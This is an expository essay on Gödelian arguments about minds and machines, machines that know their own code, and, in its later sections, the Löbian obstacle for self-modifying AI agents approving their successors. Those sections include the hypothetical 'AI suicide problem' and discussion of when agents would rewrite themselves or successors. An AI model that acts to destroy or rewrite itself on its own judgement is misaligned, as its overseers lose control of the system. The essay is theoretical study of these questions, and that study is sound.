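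Gödel did think he had proved the weaker result that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human proof can solve. Suppose the mind is equivalent to a machine and knows only truths. By Gödel's theorem, there is a truth that the machine never prints. It never prints the negation either, because the negation is false, so the mind cannot settle the question. Koellner confirms that this argument works in a formal system with standard axioms for knowledge and truth.

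### Fallible and idealised mathematicians

Turing remarked that such theorems limit only infallible machines, which suggests a quick reply to Lucas. Real mathematicians make mistakes, so his argument may not apply to them. If my mathematical beliefs contain a contradiction, everything follows from them, including G, and line 2 fails.

Defenders of the argument reply that it concerns idealised mathematicians. Chalmers has some sympathy with Penrose's view that people's underlying mathematical competence is sound, even if their performance sometimes goes wrong. Koellner also discusses only what an idealised mind could do in principle. He grants this idealisation for the sake of argument, though it is drastic, since such a mind knows every logical truth, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. If even a mind this powerful might be a machine, weaker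 assumptions about the mind will not help Lucas.

Chalmers also gives a reason not to rely solely on the reply that humans are fallible. If human error were the argument's only flaw, no sound machine could reproduce all of our arithmetical ability, and our mistakes would be essential to our seeing that Gödel sentences are true, which is hard to believe. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) tries to make the argument work for fallible people by assuming only that the subject is reliable on a narrow class of questions. This assumption is weaker, but it still requires that the subject never err within that class.

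### Reasoning about our own knowledge

Penrose's 1994 book contains a second argument, which does not require me to see that F is sound by examining it. Suppose I learn that I am F. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is the larger system F′, which adds the statement "I am F" to F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ now captures all my reasoning, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Strictly, this shows only that I cannot know I am F. Chalmers notes that this would still be striking, since it would rule out even discovering empirically that I am F.

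He traces the contradiction to the premise that I know I am consistent. If a reasoner with closure, necessitation and positive introspection believes it is consistent, it ends up believing a contradiction, as the earlier discussion of Löb's theorem showed. That result does not assume that the reasoner is a machine, so Penrose cannot use the contradiction to show that we are not machines. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* finds that his argument cannot be straightforwardly formalised in any consistent theory. Koellner (2018) argues in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* that the argument requires notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences about truth and provability, and that the liar and knower paradoxes arise from such notions.

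*Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the usual formula for consistency demands more than consistency itself does, and that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in another sense, by checking its actual derivations. If so, machines do not have the limitation that Lucas described. But Löb's theorem still rules out self-attributed accuracy for Peano arithmetic.

Schwarz (2025) objects more generally that Lucas assumes we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge, which the knower paradox gives us reason to doubt. The easiest way out of that paradox is to deny that I come to know the knower sentence by following its proof. But Lucas assumes in line 3 that I come to know G in this way.

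Schwarz's second example does not assume that my beliefs are true. Suppose that my mathematical beliefs are consistent with Peano arithmetic and that a program can list them. Then "no contradiction follows in Peano arithmetic from what I believe" does not itself follow from what I believe. He argues that the result still holds if no program can list my beliefs, as long as I have positive introspection.

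Readers of his blog found weaknesses in both examples. One pointed out that the sentence in the knower paradox may be too complicated for a human to grasp. Schwarz replied that a smarter agent would face the same paradox. The reader also noted that "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" need not be a mathematical belief. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0=0 could also believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent. Schwarz accepted that this leaves a gap in his second argument. Another comment suggested that the knower paradox is a version of the liar paradox, since replacing "known" with "true, and the sky is blue" produces a similar contradiction.

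Schwarz concludes that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, so no serious philosophical argument can rest on them. The claim of inconsistency is debatable, because there are consistent theories of knowledge. But to answer the objection, Lucas would have to say which theory he is using. The objection also has an advantage over the reply from fallibility, since it applies even to idealised mathematicians.

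### Reinhardt's theorem

One such theory treats knowledge as an operator, so the language has no knower sentence. In the 1980s William Reinhardt used this approach to show that a machine cannot know both which program it is and that everything it knows is true. Samuel Alexander's *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a short proof.

Here a machine is a program that prints, one after another, the sentences it knows. Every program has a code number, and W*ₑ* is the set of codes of the sentences that program *e* prints. Alexander makes five assumptions:

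- The machine knows every tautology.
- Its knowledge is closed under deduction.
- It knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic.
- It knows that the three assumptions above hold.
- Everything it knows is true.

The order of the assumptions matters because the fourth does not cover the fifth, so the machine must be accurate but need not know that it is. Alexander says that Reinhardt in effect reversed these two assumptions, which brought in self-attributed accuracy without listing it.

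Now suppose that the machine also has self-attributed accuracy, K(Kφ→φ), and knows that its code is *e*, meaning that for every φ, it knows that Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝∈W*ₑ*. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "program *e* does not print G".

1. G ↔ ⌜G⌝∉W*ₑ*, by the diagonal lemma.
2. KG ↔ ⌜G⌝∈W*ₑ*, because the machine knows this and everything it knows is true.
3. KG→G, by accuracy.
4. G. If G were false, program *e* would print it by line 1, the machine would know it by line 2, and it would be true by line 3.
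5. The machine knows line 1, because it is a theorem of arithmetic.
6. The machine knows line 2, because it knows its code.
7. The machine knows line 3, by self-attributed accuracy.
8. KG, from lines 5, 6 and 7 by closure, because G follows logically from lines 1, 2 and 3.
9. ⌜G⌝∈W*ₑ*, from lines 2 and 8. By line 1, G is false, which contradicts line 4.

Line 7 is the only step that uses self-attributed accuracy. Without that step, the machine knows only that if it is right about G, then G is true.

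The proof also shows why the operator no longer protects the machine from the knower paradox. G is a sentence of arithmetic that does not mention knowledge. But a machine that knows its own code knows that "program *e* does not print G" is equivalent to "I do not know G", so G is a knower sentence for this machine.

### Knowing that one is some machine

Reinhardt's theorem does not show that the mind is not a machine. Koellner separates three claims, where "the mind" is the idealised mathematical mind:

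- Some program prints exactly what the mind knows.
- The mind knows that some program does this.
- There is a particular program of which the mind knows that it does this.

The theorem refutes only the third claim. Reinhardt proved that the first is consistent with standard axioms for knowledge, truth and arithmetic, including the assumption that the agent attributes accuracy to itself. He conjectured that the second is also consistent, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. The second claim is like knowing that one of the keys on a ring opens the door without knowing which one.

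Koellner points out that no argument from these axioms alone can therefore prove that the mind is not a machine. Lucas and Penrose would need to add an assumption, and Koellner finds no assumption in the early arguments that the axioms don't already include. This point is more decisive than identifying a gap in line 3, because it also rules out any repair that uses only the same axioms.

A machine that trusts itself is fairly easy to construct if it does not have to know that it is a machine. Alexander simplifies a method that goes back to Stewart Shapiro:

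1. Take his five assumptions and the axioms of Peano arithmetic as a theory. Accuracy is one of its axioms.
2. Let the machine know φ if φ is true *and* the theory proves φ. This is not circular, because whether Kφ is true depends only on the shorter sentence φ and on what the theory proves.
3. Accuracy now holds by definition, and the other axioms hold too.
4. Since "Kφ→φ" is true and the theory proves it, the machine knows it.
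5. Since all the axioms are true, everything the theory proves is true. The word "true" in step 2 therefore excludes nothing, and a program can print what the machine knows by listing the theory's theorems.

A machine that knows its own truthfulness but not its own program knows that it is consistent, because it knows that everything it knows is true and that a contradiction cannot be true. This is compatible with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem prevents the machine from proving that a certain program never prints a contradiction, but the machine does not know that this program is its own.

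Carlson's machine also knows that it has some program. For example, it knows that some program lists exactly those numbers *x* for which it knows that the *x*th Turing machine runs forever. This is much harder because the machine's belief in its own truthfulness has to cover this knowledge too. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander 2013) explains that Carlson's proof divides knowledge into levels. The proof relies on sophisticated results about the ordinals, numbers that continue the count beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Alexander proves a weaker version of Carlson's result by elementary methods. His main theorem is that a truthful agent remains truthful after being taught that it is truthful, if its knowledge is sufficiently "generic".

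Alexander and Arthur Paul Pedersen define a simplified version of this notion in a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the Nineteenth conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge*, edited by Verbrugge. A set of axioms about an agent's knowledge is generic if the axioms stay true whatever else the agent learns. Closure is generic, but accuracy is not, because the agent might learn something false.

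This suggests an intuitive reason why a machine can trust itself if it knows only that it has some program. When a machine learns something new, it prints more sentences. "Some program prints what I know" can then remain true, but "program *e* prints what I know" may become false. Suppose a machine correctly believes that it is program *e*, and we teach it that it is accurate. It can now prove G, which program *e* never prints, so its belief about its own program is now false.

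Koellner reports two other theorems by Reinhardt about a mind that knows it is accurate. If this mind knows that everything program *e* prints is true, it knows a truth that *e* does not print. If instead it knows that *e* prints everything the mind knows, it cannot know that *e* is consistent. Such a mind can therefore know quite a lot about a program, as long as it does not know that the program is its own.

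### Building a machine that knows its code

Alexander's other machine knows which program it is. To construct it, we have to write a program that includes the statement "I am program *e*", where *e* is the program's own number. We cannot write the program first and fill in its number afterwards, because changing the number in the statement also changes the program.

Kleene's recursion theorem solves this problem. Suppose that a computable procedure turns each number *e* into the number *f*(*e*) of some program. The theorem states that for at least one *e*, programs *e* and *f*(*e*) print exactly the same sentences. It relies on the same kind of self-copying as the turnstile program that correctly predicts its own successor. The construction has five steps:

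1. For each number *e*, write down a theory A(*e*). It contains arithmetic, the laws that the machine knows every tautology and that its knowledge is closed, and the statement Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝∈W*ₑ* for every sentence φ. It also states that the machine knows these axioms. It does *not* contain accuracy.
2. Let *f*(*e*) be the number of a program that prints everything A(*e*) proves. For most choices of *e* this is a different program from *e*, so the theory is wrong about which program the machine is.
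3. Use Kleene's theorem to choose an *e* for which programs *e* and *f*(*e*) print the same sentences.
4. Let the machine know exactly what A(*e*) proves. It then knows φ if and only if program *f*(*e*) prints φ, which is the case if and only if program *e* prints φ. The machine's belief about its code is therefore true.
5. Check that the other axioms are true. The arithmetic is true of the ordinary numbers, closure holds because the theorems of A(*e*) are closed under deduction, and the machine does know the axioms that A(*e*) says it knows.

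All the axioms of A(*e*) are therefore true, and so is everything they imply. Since the machine knows only what they imply, it is accurate. We can see this from outside the machine, but its accuracy is not one of its axioms, and by Reinhardt's theorem it cannot know that it is accurate.

In *A machine that knows its own code* (2013), Alexander extends the construction to a machine with positive introspection. This machine knows each of its axioms, knows that it knows them, and so on. Any proof of φ uses finitely many axioms, so the machine can infer that it knows φ from knowing that it knows those axioms.

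This machine meets the conditions of Löb's theorem, because its knowledge of its own code provides the self-referential sentences the theorem requires. It is therefore one of Smullyan's modest reasoners, meaning it knows "if I know φ, then φ" only when it already knows φ.

### Axioms that are true of the machine but not known to it

The construction works because the machine is accurate but does not know that it is. Standard systems rule this out, because their necessitation rule makes the agent know every axiom. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander, 2012) changes the rule by dividing axioms into "global" ones, which the agent fully trusts, and "local" ones, which are true but which the agent may not know. We may then infer Kφ from a proof of φ only if the proof uses no local axioms.

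In Alexander's system for the code-knowing machine, accuracy is local and the other axioms are global. Lines 1 to 4 of Reinhardt's proof still prove G, but they use accuracy, so we cannot conclude that the machine knows G.

Alexander justifies the rule by asking why necessitation seemed reasonable. If we can prove something, the agent can follow our proof and come to know it too, but only if it knows the axioms we used.

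John Myhill had restricted necessitation to sentences of arithmetic in 1960. His rule and Alexander's differ on Goodstein's theorem, a truth about numbers that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Suppose we describe someone who knows only what follows from Peano arithmetic, and we want to assert that Goodstein's theorem is true and that she does not know it. Myhill's rule lets us infer that she does know it, because the theorem is a sentence of arithmetic, while Alexander's rule does not allow this inference, because the theorem is a local axiom.

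Alexander's rule also blocks Montague's version of the knower paradox. The system is consistent if knowledge is a predicate, accuracy is local, and arithmetic, closure and positive introspection are global. Montague's proof still shows that the agent does not know the knower sentence, which is therefore true, but it no longer shows that the agent knows it. The rule keeps classical logic and allows the full range of self-referential sentences.

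The rule alone does not solve every paradox. In one formal version of the surprise exam, the contradiction remains even if we drop accuracy entirely. Alexander therefore also weakens the teacher's announcement. The teacher now says that either the students will not know the day of the exam just beforehand, or they will know a contradiction. Alexander adds the second possibility because students who know a contradiction know everything by closure, so no exam could surprise them in the usual sense. The new system is consistent if there is more than one possible day. He leaves open whether a truthful machine could know its own code and also attend a class where the teacher announces a surprise exam.

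### What each machine can conclude about itself

| Machine | Knows that it is accurate? | Knows its program? | Can conclude | Cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out by Reinhardt | Yes | Yes, exactly | Everything, because it is inconsistent | Nothing is out of reach |
| Carlson's | Yes | Only that it has one | "Whatever I know is true"; "I am consistent"; "some program prints what I know" | "I am program *e*"; "program *e* prints only truths", where *e* is its own program |
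| Alexander's, with positive introspection | No, but it is accurate | Yes, exactly | "I am program *e*"; "I know φ", whenever it does | "Whatever I know is true"; "I am consistent"; "I do not know φ", for any φ |

The last entry follows from Löb's theorem, as it did for agents that obey the provability logic GL. Carlson's machine can know that it does not know some sentences, such as "0 is not equal to 0".

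Gödel anticipated the choice between these machines. According to Koellner, Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that a theorem-proving computer might be equivalent to human mathematical intuition, but that if so, either we would not know exactly how the computer was specified or we would not know that it worked correctly.

One objection to Alexander's machine is that it does not really have knowledge, because anyone who understands what knowledge is knows that whatever is known must be true. Alexander replies with a distinction from Gödel's 1951 lecture between what is true in mathematics and what we can prove. A mathematician might have empirical reasons to think her mathematics is sound without being able to prove it. If K covers only what she can prove, then Kφ→φ can be true without K(Kφ→φ) being true.

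This is a good defence if K means mathematical proof, but a weaker one if K is meant to cover everything the machine knows, because the machine's empirical reasons for trusting itself would then count too. Alexander also argues that a truthful machine that knows its own code could be useful, and that calling it merely a "believing" machine would wrongly suggest that it might say something false. But the machine cannot rule out that it might say something false, so it could not give its users the assurance that its designer can.

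Alexander describes two sequences of machines in which each machine knows the exact code of every machine below it and knows that those machines are accurate. In the first sequence, each machine also knows its own exact code and the codes of the machines above it. In the second, each machine also knows that it is accurate and that it has some program. Both sequences require an ordering with no infinite descent. Alexander shows that if the machines also know some basic facts about computable ordinals, they cannot form an infinite descending chain in which each machine trusts the next one below.

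## Agents that must trust their successors

Alexander's chains of machines, in which each machine trusts those below it, cannot descend forever. A similar limit arises when an agent designs its own replacement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Their "tiling" agents approve building agents very like themselves, which do the same in turn, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

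Suppose a program runs a dam, and its goal is to keep the reservoir from ever overflowing. It could write a faster program to replace it. It can't work out in advance everything the faster program will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need the faster program. In their 2015 technical report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent than it is. The agent has to approve its successor based on general knowledge of how the successor reasons.

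### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, the agent reasons in a theory T, which contains arithmetic and some facts about the world. Let G mean that the agent achieves its goal. The agent takes an action *a* only if T proves *a*→G, meaning that G will hold if the agent does *a*. Building a successor is also an action, so it needs a proof too. Suppose the successor uses the same theory and the same rule. The agent can read the successor's program and reason as follows:

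1. The successor will take some action *b*.
2. Prov(⌜*b*→G⌝), because the successor acts only when T proves this.
3. *b*→G, because what T proves is true.
4. G, from lines 1 and 3.

The argument fails at line 3. The agent does not know which action the successor will choose, so T has to prove "if T proves *b*→G, then *b*→G" for every action *b* that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves *b*→G. The agent can therefore approve the successor only after showing that every action the successor might take is acceptable, which is the work the agent wanted to hand over. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle.

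T may be sound, and the agent may know exactly how its successor works, but the agent cannot conclude that everything T proves is true. It cannot trust a successor with a more powerful theory either, because trusting a theory that contains all of T includes trusting T. It can trust only a successor whose theory is weaker than T.

The obstacle affects even an agent that builds nothing, since its own program, running the dam tomorrow, is also a successor. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the "AI suicide problem". An agent with a strict safety rule may want to destroy itself, because it cannot prove that it will be safe if it keeps running.

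Practical systems rarely choose their actions by proving theorems, so this problem may not be relevant to them. In comments for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, MIRI replied that the systems it has in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more closely than humans do. This answers the objection that the model is meant literally, but it does not show that a system that reasons differently would meet the same obstacle.

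### A ladder of theories

A parent can trust a weaker successor if the parent's theory includes the soundness of the successor's theory. In one ladder of such theories, rung 0 is Peano arithmetic. Rung 1 adds "if rung 0 proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, rung 2 adds the same for rung 1, and so on. All these theories are sound, because each adds only true statements about the one below.

An agent on rung 100 can approve a successor on rung 99. Line 3 of the argument now requires only the soundness of rung 99, which is one of the agent's axioms. The successor can approve an agent on rung 98, and after 100 handovers the agent in charge reasons in plain Peano arithmetic. Its successor would have to use an even weaker theory. An agent that upgraded its software every day would reach this point in just over three months.

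The last agent in the line, at rung 0, cannot prove some things that its predecessors could, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which rung 1 proves. It reasons from fewer axioms, even if its hardware is much faster.

An agent that starts higher still runs out of handovers eventually. We can define a theory that contains every numbered rung, and an agent using it may pick a successor on any of them, such as rung one million. But once it picks one, only finitely many handovers remain. Theories higher up, indexed by the ordinals that Alexander's machines also use, only postpone this choice, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

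### The waterfall and the procrastination paradox

Herreshoff's "waterfall" avoids the bottom rung by not specifying where it is. One version uses a computer search for a contradiction in standard set theory, which checks one possible proof at each step. The agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and agent *n* reasons with Peano arithmetic plus the axioms "if the search has found nothing by step *n*, then whatever agent *n*+1 proves is true". Mathematicians expect the search never to find a contradiction. For any particular *n*, agent *n* can run the search for *n* steps and see that it has found nothing. It then trusts agent *n*+1, which trusts agent *n*+2, and so on without end.

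This leads to no contradiction if set theory is consistent. The agents cannot rule out that the search will succeed at some very late step. If it did, the axioms after that step would add nothing, so the agents there would have only Peano arithmetic, and the whole chain would be a very long ordinary ladder.

But the agents may never get anything done. Suppose that one of them has to inspect the dam wall at some point, and that each agent carries out the inspection unless it can prove that a later agent will. Agent 0 reasons about agent 1:

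1. Agent 1 either inspects the wall or proves that a later agent will.
2. If it proves this, a later agent will inspect the wall, because what agent 1 proves is true.
3. Either way, some agent after agent 0 will inspect the wall.

So agent 0 leaves the job to others. Every later agent reasons the same way about its successor, and nobody ever inspects the wall. This is the procrastination paradox, in which an endless chain of complete trust leads the agents to prove something false. They remain consistent only because they cannot rule out that the search will end and that the agents after that point, having no one to rely on, will do the inspection.

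According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a modified "consistency waterfall" solves the paradox. Each agent trusts the next only to be consistent, which is enough for goals about what must never happen. Suppose agent 1 proves that the reservoir will never overflow. If it did overflow, agent 1 could prove that from a finite record of the event, which would make agent 1 inconsistent. Agent 0 can therefore rely on the proof, but it couldn't rely on a proof that someone will eventually inspect the wall. No finite record could show that claim to be false, so an agent can't justify putting off the inspection by trusting a successor's proof that it will happen.

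In both waterfalls, the agent must still change its theory at every step, because agent *n* trusts agent *n*+1 but not a copy of itself. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself each time it examined its own code.

### Parametric polymorphism

Another workaround lets every agent use the same theory. Its inventors first called it parametric polymorphism and later model polymorphism, and Fallenstein and Soares presented it at a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2014. The theory, which we can call P, has a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. In a simple version, P consists of Peano arithmetic and the following axiom for every sentence φ(κ):

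If κ is greater than 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1) is true.

P trusts its own proofs, but at a discount of one. The agent's rule has to change as well. It now takes an action only if P proves that the reservoir will be safe for the next κ days if it does so. To approve a successor that takes over tomorrow with the same theory and rule, it reasons like this:

1. If κ is 0, there are no days to worry about.
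2. If κ is greater than 0, the agent checks directly that the reservoir will be safe today.
3. Tomorrow the successor will take an action only if P proves that the action keeps the reservoir safe for κ days.
4. By the axiom, the reservoir will then be safe for κ−1 days from tomorrow.
5. Together with today, this makes κ days.

The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument, and no one has to move down a rung.

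The theory is sound for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the axiom does not apply and cannot be false. If P is true when κ is *n*, then everything P proves is also true when κ is *n*, which is what the axiom requires when κ is *n*+1. An outside observer can therefore conclude that the reservoir will be safe for any number of days. The agent cannot reach this conclusion itself, because it cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, then for any sentence that does not mention κ, it could prove that the sentence is true if P proves it. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every such sentence.

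The agent therefore trusts its copies only about goals that it can count down. Suppose it sees a copy of itself face the same decision and open the sluice gate. It knows that the copy must have proved this safe for κ days, but the axiom lets it infer safety for only κ−1. Its own rule requires κ, so it has to repeat the whole calculation. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls this the imitation problem. According to the same summary, Yudkowsky complained that the agent trusts future versions of itself only because they are in the future. It still wants its successors to differ from it, but only by being later in time.

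It may be a good thing that the agent cannot just copy its double. A commenter on the summary imagined a perfect predictor that tells the agent it is about to take a certain action. If the agent trusted its own choices, it would infer that the action must be safe and take it, whatever it was, without anyone having checked. The problem was therefore restricted to copies that have made the decision on their own. The commenter's broader point is convincing, since a chain of trust is worth something only if some agent in it has done the verification, and the procrastination paradox arises when none has.

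### Acting on what is assertible

The agent also has trouble trusting its own past reasoning. Suppose it proves a difficult theorem, records the theorem in a notebook and reads the entry a week later. The agent can tell from the entry that it proved the theorem, but it cannot infer that the theorem is true. It has to find the proof again and check it.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) collects several puzzles of this kind. In each, a machine is allowed to act once it has verified some sentence φ.

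- An assistant that reasons in the same theory reports that it has proved φ. The machine must check the proof line by line, although it knows how the check will turn out.
- The machine has a short proof that φ is provable, but the proof of φ itself is astronomically long.
- φ is a claim about all numbers, and the machine has proved that it can prove each instance. It still cannot conclude that φ is true.
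- The machine has proved "φ, or φ is provable", and can't infer φ.

We could let the machine act whenever it proves that φ is provable. This handles the assistant and the long proof, but not the other two cases. We also cannot let it ignore the words "it is provable that" wherever they occur. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic proves that if its own consistency is provable, then so is 0 = 1. Without the references to provability, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

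Weaver's solution is to add a predicate for assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Write □φ for "φ is assertible". His axioms include closure, and they let the box pass through "and", "or" and "for all numbers", so that if every instance of a generalisation is assertible, the generalisation is assertible too. They also include a principle called capture:

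φ→□φ

The converse, □φ→φ, is not an axiom. Weaver finds it suspect because it implies that every justification is valid, including any that rely on the principle itself. He also drops the law that either □φ or ¬□φ must hold, because two justifications might each depend on whether the other is valid.

With these restrictions, self-reference does not lead to a contradiction. Let L be equivalent to ¬□L. If L were true, it would be assertible by capture, but L means that it is not assertible. So ¬L is a theorem, and by capture it is assertible. The argument stops there because the system lacks □L→L. If the system had it, it could combine it with ¬L to prove ¬□L, which is equivalent to L, contradicting ¬L.

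Weaver adds to a theory S of arithmetic the predicate, its axioms and a statement that all the axioms so far are assertible, and proves that the resulting system can show that everything it proves is assertible. The earlier axioms are assertible by the added statement, the added statement is assertible by capture, and whatever follows from them is assertible by closure. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. In this sense it "effectively" verifies its own soundness, but it does not prove that its theorems are true or that it is consistent, so it does not violate Löb's or Gödel's theorem.

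The machine may then act because its designer adds a rule that if φ permits an action, so does □φ. This "box rule" solves all four puzzles and the notebook problem. For example, if the machine has proved "φ, or φ is provable", it infers that φ is assertible in either case, so it can act without believing φ.

The system's axioms do not guarantee that assertible sentences are true, since they remain consistent if *every* sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1. Weaver shows that if S is consistent but has the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the enlarged system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so the box rule could allow disastrous actions. He also proves that if S is sound, no false sentence of arithmetic is provably assertible, however many boxes precede it. A designer who is confident that S is sound therefore has good reason to install the box rule. The machine itself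 cannot prove that the rule is safe, because such a proof would imply the machine's own consistency, so the assurance comes from outside the machine, as with Alexander's code-knowing machine.

### Why the box rule is not enough for successors

In each of the four puzzles, the question is whether the machine may act on one particular sentence. Weaver recognises that the case of a successor with permission to act is harder, because the parent must approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. He suggests forbidding the successor to act, which makes it a theorem-proving assistant, and the parent can use the box rule on its reports. But then the parent can't hand over control, which was its aim.

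For successors that do act, he proposes a countdown of boxes. Let κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on be symbols with κ₁ = κ₂+1, κ₂ = κ₃+1 and so on. Agent 1 may act if it proves that its action leads to the goal G with κ₁ boxes in front of it, agent 2 needs G with κ₂ boxes, and so on. Agent 1 can then approve agent 2:

1. Agent 2 acts only if it proves that its action leads to G with κ₂ boxes.
2. Whatever it proves is assertible, which adds one box.
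3. Building agent 2 therefore leads to G with κ₂+1 boxes, and that is agent 1's own standard.

All the agents use the same theory, and the chain never ends. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all the equations, because they would have to decrease forever. But any finite number of the equations can hold together, and a proof can use only finitely many, so no proof reaches a contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He calls the solution nonstandard, as he does Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, and doubts that a standard one exists. The solution depends on his assumption that the theorems about his original system carry over to this one.

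*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* also concludes that ignoring boxes solves the notebook problem but not the Löbian obstacle. An agent that watches a copy of itself can show that the copy proved "this action is safe" preceded by some number of boxes, but it cannot tell how many. The box rule works for any specific number of boxes, but the agent cannot apply it without knowing the number.

### Must an agent prove that it is sound?

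In an online discussion in 2021, Rogers argued that the obstacle rests on a misunderstanding. A logic consists of formulas and rules for manipulating them. Whether its theorems are true depends on what the formulas refer to, and the logic does not determine that. Every agent that acts on its conclusions already assumes that they fit the world. This assumption is about the interpretation of the logic, so the agent need not prove it inside the logic. The agent can apply the same assumption to a proof from any source, including a successor.

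Rogers compared this to a chess program. The program's code does not include the claim that its rules are the real rules of chess, and the program can choose a move without that claim. Rogers accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs in the 2013 paper, and disputed only their relevance.

Abram Demski replied that the belief matters only if it affects what the agent does. An agent that reasons in a logic L and also acts on the belief that L is sound is in effect using a stronger logic, L plus the soundness of L. It can trust agents that rely on L alone, but not agents that, like itself, also rely on the belief that L is sound. Demski distinguished the principles an agent relies on in practice from those it explicitly endorses. An agent can reason in L without endorsing L, just as a person can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to explain it. The Löbian obstacle is that a logical agent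 cannot endorse everything it relies on.

Rogers answered that the parent only needs the successor to produce valid proofs in L. The successor does not have to believe anything, since it could produce the proofs by manipulating symbols that mean nothing to it.

This proposal works for only one handover. The parent believes that L is sound, and the successor acts only on proofs in L, so the parent can approve it. But the successor may later want to build a successor of its own. To approve that agent, the first successor would have to act on the belief that L is sound, which is not a theorem of L. The original parent would then have to approve an agent that acts on more than proofs in L, which it cannot do in general. Rogers is right that designers need not prove the soundness of the logics they use, and that no argument about formulas alone could give them that assurance. But the difficulty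 returns when an agent must itself design a successor.

### Limiting the length of proofs

Löb's theorem is about what a theory can prove with no limit on time or memory, but a real program can search only for proofs up to a certain length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that this limit does not by itself remove the difficulty of trusting a successor that has the same limit.

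Critch measures a proof by the number of characters it takes to write out. Let □ₖφ now mean that φ has a proof of at most *k* characters, and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. In a simple case, his theorem is as follows:

If the theory proves, for all *k* at once, that □ₖ*p*(*k*)→*p*(*k*), then it proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

The general theorem allows limits much smaller than *k*. Its proof follows Löb's but also tracks the lengths of proofs. It uses a self-referential statement ψ(*k*), which means that if ψ(*k*) has a short enough proof, then *p*(*k*) is true. Applying a general proof about all numbers to a particular number adds few characters, mostly those needed to write the number down. Even 10¹⁰⁰ has only 333 binary digits. The theory must also be able to verify that a proof exists without using many more characters than the proof itself, and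 Critch expects the length of this verification to grow only in proportion to the proof's length in practical systems. For large *k*, every proof that Löb's argument needs therefore fits within the limit.

Let *p*(*k*) be the falsehood 0 = 1 for every *k*. A theory that could prove "for every limit *k*, 0 = 1 has no proof within *k*" would also prove 0 = 1. The agent therefore can't prove, as a general principle, that agents that reason as it does are reliable up to whatever limit they have.

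The theorem does not rule out trust with one fixed limit. If the limit is 1,000 characters, the parent can in principle check every possible proof within it. The parent can then establish "if φ has a proof within the limit, then φ", either because one of those proofs proves φ or because none does and the condition is false. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings to check, so the parent's argument would be far longer than any proof the successor could write. Each successor trusted in this way must therefore be limited to much shorter proofs than its parent, rather than to a weaker theory.

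The effect that blocks self-trust can also be useful. It lets the programs of Barasz and colleagues cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by proving that the other will cooperate. Those programs search for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch's FairBot follows the same rule with a limit *k* on its search, and two FairBots still cooperate once *k* is large enough. If *p*(*k*) is the statement "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate", then a short enough proof of *p*(*k*) makes it true, because each FairBot cooperates when it finds such a proof. The condition of the theorem therefore holds. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked either predicted that the two programs would wait for each other until both searches ran out, and then defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

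Earlier programs that a computer could run cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so adding a comment to one program's code made both defect. Critch's result covers any two programs that cooperate when they find a suitable proof, however differently they are written. An agent can thus rely on what another agent will do without endorsing the other's theory in general. This works for two FairBots because each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, but proving that an action is safe has no effect on whether it is safe.

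### Agents that maximise expected utility

Later work on tiling moves away from agents that must prove their actions good. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. They also redefine trust, so that one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The Löbian obstacle does not apply directly to agents that reason with probabilities, but probabilistic self-trust has its own problems.

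Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, introduced by Wei Dai, under which an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it learned what situation it was in. In one version of the theory, the agent starts by choosing a complete plan, with an action for everything it might observe. They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the value of a plan depends only on outward behaviour. This is because, for any plan in which the agent rewrites its own code, there is an equally good plan that produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting.

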